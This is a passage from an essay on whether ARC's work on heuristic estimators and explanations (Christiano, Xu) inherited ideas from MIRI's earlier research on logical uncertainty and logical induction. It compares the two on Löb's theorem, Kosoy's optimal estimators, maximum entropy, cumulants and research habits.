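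Christiano and colleagues discuss whether a heuristic estimator could avoid the problem. They suggest that if the estimator is shown that a good argument for X being large exists, but not the argument itself, it could raise its estimate of X at once. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, because the estimator treats the existence of the argument as a reason that other reasons may outweigh. It never has to assume that if some argument makes its estimate large, then X is large.

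They also sketch how such an estimator might come to believe that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, contains no contradiction. ZFC can prove that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. An estimator that trusts itself could conclude from the existence of those proofs that every finite set is almost surely consistent, and infer the same about the whole of ZFC. A logical inductor, by contrast, never becomes certain that the axioms it relies on are consistent.

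The paper calls this discussion speculative and advises most readers to skip it. It cites Löb directly and no work from MIRI. But Christiano wrote the 2013 paper about self-reference with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, so his interest in the question plausibly dates from then.

ARC's 2024 condition of iterated estimation is even closer to MIRI's result that a logical inductor trusts its own later estimates. But ARC's researchers say they were inspired by ordinary probability theory, which has long had a law of iterated expectations and the related idea of a martingale. An influence from logical induction is plausible but undocumented. MIRI proved its result for logical inductors, whereas ARC imposed its condition as a requirement and has not found an estimator that meets it along with its other requirements.

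Xu's interview with Filan suggests that the same idea can also be reached by considering misleading arguments. Suppose a searcher calculates four terms of a sum, finds that two are positive, and presents only those two. Xu proposed giving the estimator all four terms. The searcher can't know a term's value before calculating it, so if the presumption of independence is right on average, each new term is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, and even a hostile search can't systematically mislead the estimator. In effect, this means the estimator's errors are unpredictable, and Xu reached this idea without mentioning logical induction.

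Kosoy's optimal estimators are another close match. ARC's accuracy condition has the same form as Kosoy's test for patterns in the errors, but uses a narrower set of tests. The 2022 paper doesn't cite Kosoy. The idea also has an older source in statistics, where the error of the best least-squares estimate is uncorrelated with the information used to make it.

ARC's work came to resemble Kosoy's theory more closely after ARC changed direction in 2025. Both Kosoy's theory and ARC's matching sampling principle have random questions, an efficient program, a string of advice and a mean squared error. However, Kosoy compares the program with every other efficient program, while ARC compares it with sampling, and only ARC requires the estimate to be mechanistic. Both use standard ingredients of average-case complexity theory, so ARC more likely reached its version independently, and the claim that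 it borrowed directly from Kosoy is unsupported.

There is little evidence that ARC's estimators drew on the markets and traders in "Logical Induction" (2016). The estimators have no prices, budgets or record of past bets. Winer's comparison with a clever gambler is weak evidence of influence, because Ramsey and de Finetti had interpreted probabilities as betting odds long before MIRI existed.

### Independence, cumulants and sampling

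The central idea of ARC's programme has a documented source outside MIRI, namely Tao's heuristics. Christiano and colleagues also cite a longer tradition. In 1971, for example, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam replaced the perfect powers in Fermat's last theorem with random sets of similar density and proved that the corresponding statement is almost surely true.

Demski's 2012 approximation also treats sentences as independent until a conflict appears, but only as a side effect of drawing them at random. ARC cites Demski only on logical uncertainty and non-dogmatism, so the claim that ARC took its default presumption of independence from Demski is unsupported.

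Maximum entropy, the principle Hutter and colleagues used to choose among coherent beliefs, is a better test because ARC tried it too. When Filan asked why ARC didn't just use it, Xu answered that ARC had considered many versions and found all of them unsatisfying. One problem appears in a circuit with two inputs, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, when someone adds an AND gate that takes both inputs but whose output is unused. The gate outputs 1 only a quarter of the time. A method designed to make every wire as uncertain as possible will raise the probability that each input is 1 to about 60%, because that brings the useless gate closer to 50%.

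This example counts only against methods that treat each wire separately, because maximising the entropy of the whole circuit's joint state would leave the inputs unchanged. Xu's broader objection applies to the joint method too. If a maximum-entropy reasoner learns that "A and B" is true half the time, it raises the probabilities of A and B to two-thirds each. That is sensible for learning from evidence, as Hutter and colleagues wanted, but Xu wanted an estimator that works forward from its premises, as a proof does, so that later calculations can't change them. ARC rejected a tool that the earlier programme had used because ARC had a different aim.

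The programme also drew on physics. Xu described the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, as an application of the presumption of independence, because it treats the particles as randomly placed and unaffected by one another. ARC hoped that other standard simplifications, such as ignoring friction, would turn out to be applications too. But Filan pointed out that friction can only slow a ball rolling down a ramp, whereas an overlooked correlation can usually push an estimate either way. Xu wasn't sure how friction fitted in. The 2022 paper also cites two studies from statistical physics, one about random logic problems and the other about the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid.

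Cumulants come from statistics. Christiano and colleagues chose them partly because they are additive across independent groups of variables. None of the main proposals for logical uncertainty used cumulants, so the claim that this choice was inherited from MIRI is unsupported.

ARC also appears to have reached the comparison with sampling independently. It was making that comparison by 2022, whereas MIRI's guarantees concerned the long run and set no target for a given amount of computing time. At a more abstract level, logical induction, Kosoy's theory and the goal of matching sampling all involve comparing a method with rivals that have limited computing power. Such comparisons are common in learning theory, Christiano's original field, which could have influenced all three.

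According to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC's plans replaced a single estimator with a family of estimators, G_m. This family also resembles a logical inductor in that its estimates improve with more computing time, but the same is true of many approximation methods. A logical inductor divides its computing time among all sentences, while G_m uses all of its time to estimate one quantity.

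ARC took its sharpest way of separating a sample from an explanation from cryptography. Suppose a program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly tell apart two scrambled circuits that compute the same function. Suppose also that a circuit C always outputs 1, and that a second circuit is identical except that it may output 0 on one secret input, which is hidden so well that nobody can feasibly find out whether it exists. If it doesn't exist, the two circuits compute the same function, so nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. A quick way to prove that scrambled C always outputs 1 would therefore also reveal whether the secret input exists, which is infeasible. Random sampling, by contrast, works just as well on the scrambled circuit as on the original.

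ARC modeled the estimator itself on the proof checker, which comes from logic and computer science. The paper also describes heuristic estimators as a type of interactive proof system with very weak guarantees. Cryptographers introduced interactive proof systems in the 1980s. In these systems, a powerful prover convinces a checker with limited computing power that a claim is true.

### Results, problems and research habits

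The strongest argument for a transfer is that the problem, the researcher and the timing all fit. Nobody can direct a logical inductor towards a particular question or give it an argument, and Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI listed the first of these limitations as an open problem. Six years later, Christiano, who had worked on the same subject with MIRI, co-wrote a paper objecting that such systems can't recognise a good argument. The paper proposes an estimator that takes both a question and arguments as input.

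ARC could have built nearly all of its programme without MIRI's earlier work on logical uncertainty. Tao's heuristics, proof checkers, cumulants and Monte Carlo sampling would still have been available, and the SmartVault problem would still have created a need for explanations. ARC also left out learning from past cases, which is the core of logical induction. It is unclear how much Christiano carried over from MIRI. He arrived at the MIRI workshop with the main idea for the 2013 paper already in mind and was training as a theoretical computer scientist, so some of what he later brought to ARC may predate his work with MIRI.

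The strength of the case for inheritance depends on what ARC is supposed to have inherited. The claim that it inherited results is unsupported. ARC's published methods don't rely on any theorem or algorithm from logical induction, and the method for wide random networks descends from cumulant propagation. ARC says the logical induction results did give it a clearer view of what they leave out.

ARC could plausibly have inherited its problem from research on logical uncertainty. Christiano worked on how to reason about unproved claims with limited computing time both before and after founding ARC, and ARC's version of that problem is narrower. But number theorists had their own version, and the 2022 paper follows theirs more closely.

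Research habits are harder to trace because researchers seldom cite them. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, described MIRI's approach to logical uncertainty. Researchers began with a vague problem, turned parts of it into formal requirements, proved some combinations possible and others impossible, and eventually met many of the requirements at once. From 2022 to 2024, ARC followed the same steps except the last. It listed six properties, relaxed one after Neyman's result about negative estimates, and looked for new properties.

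Taylor also said that MIRI typically asks how one would achieve some outcome if one had a certain capability. Xu described half of ARC's work in 2023 in almost the same terms, as working out what one could do for alignment if one already had a satisfactory notion of an explanation. The similarity is specific enough to make MIRI's influence plausible. But cryptographers also work this way, and ARC's researchers knew cryptography well. Cryptographers define what a secure system must do and build on components that nobody has yet proved secure. ARC gave up part of this approach in 2025, when it replaced lists of properties with sampling as its main benchmark.
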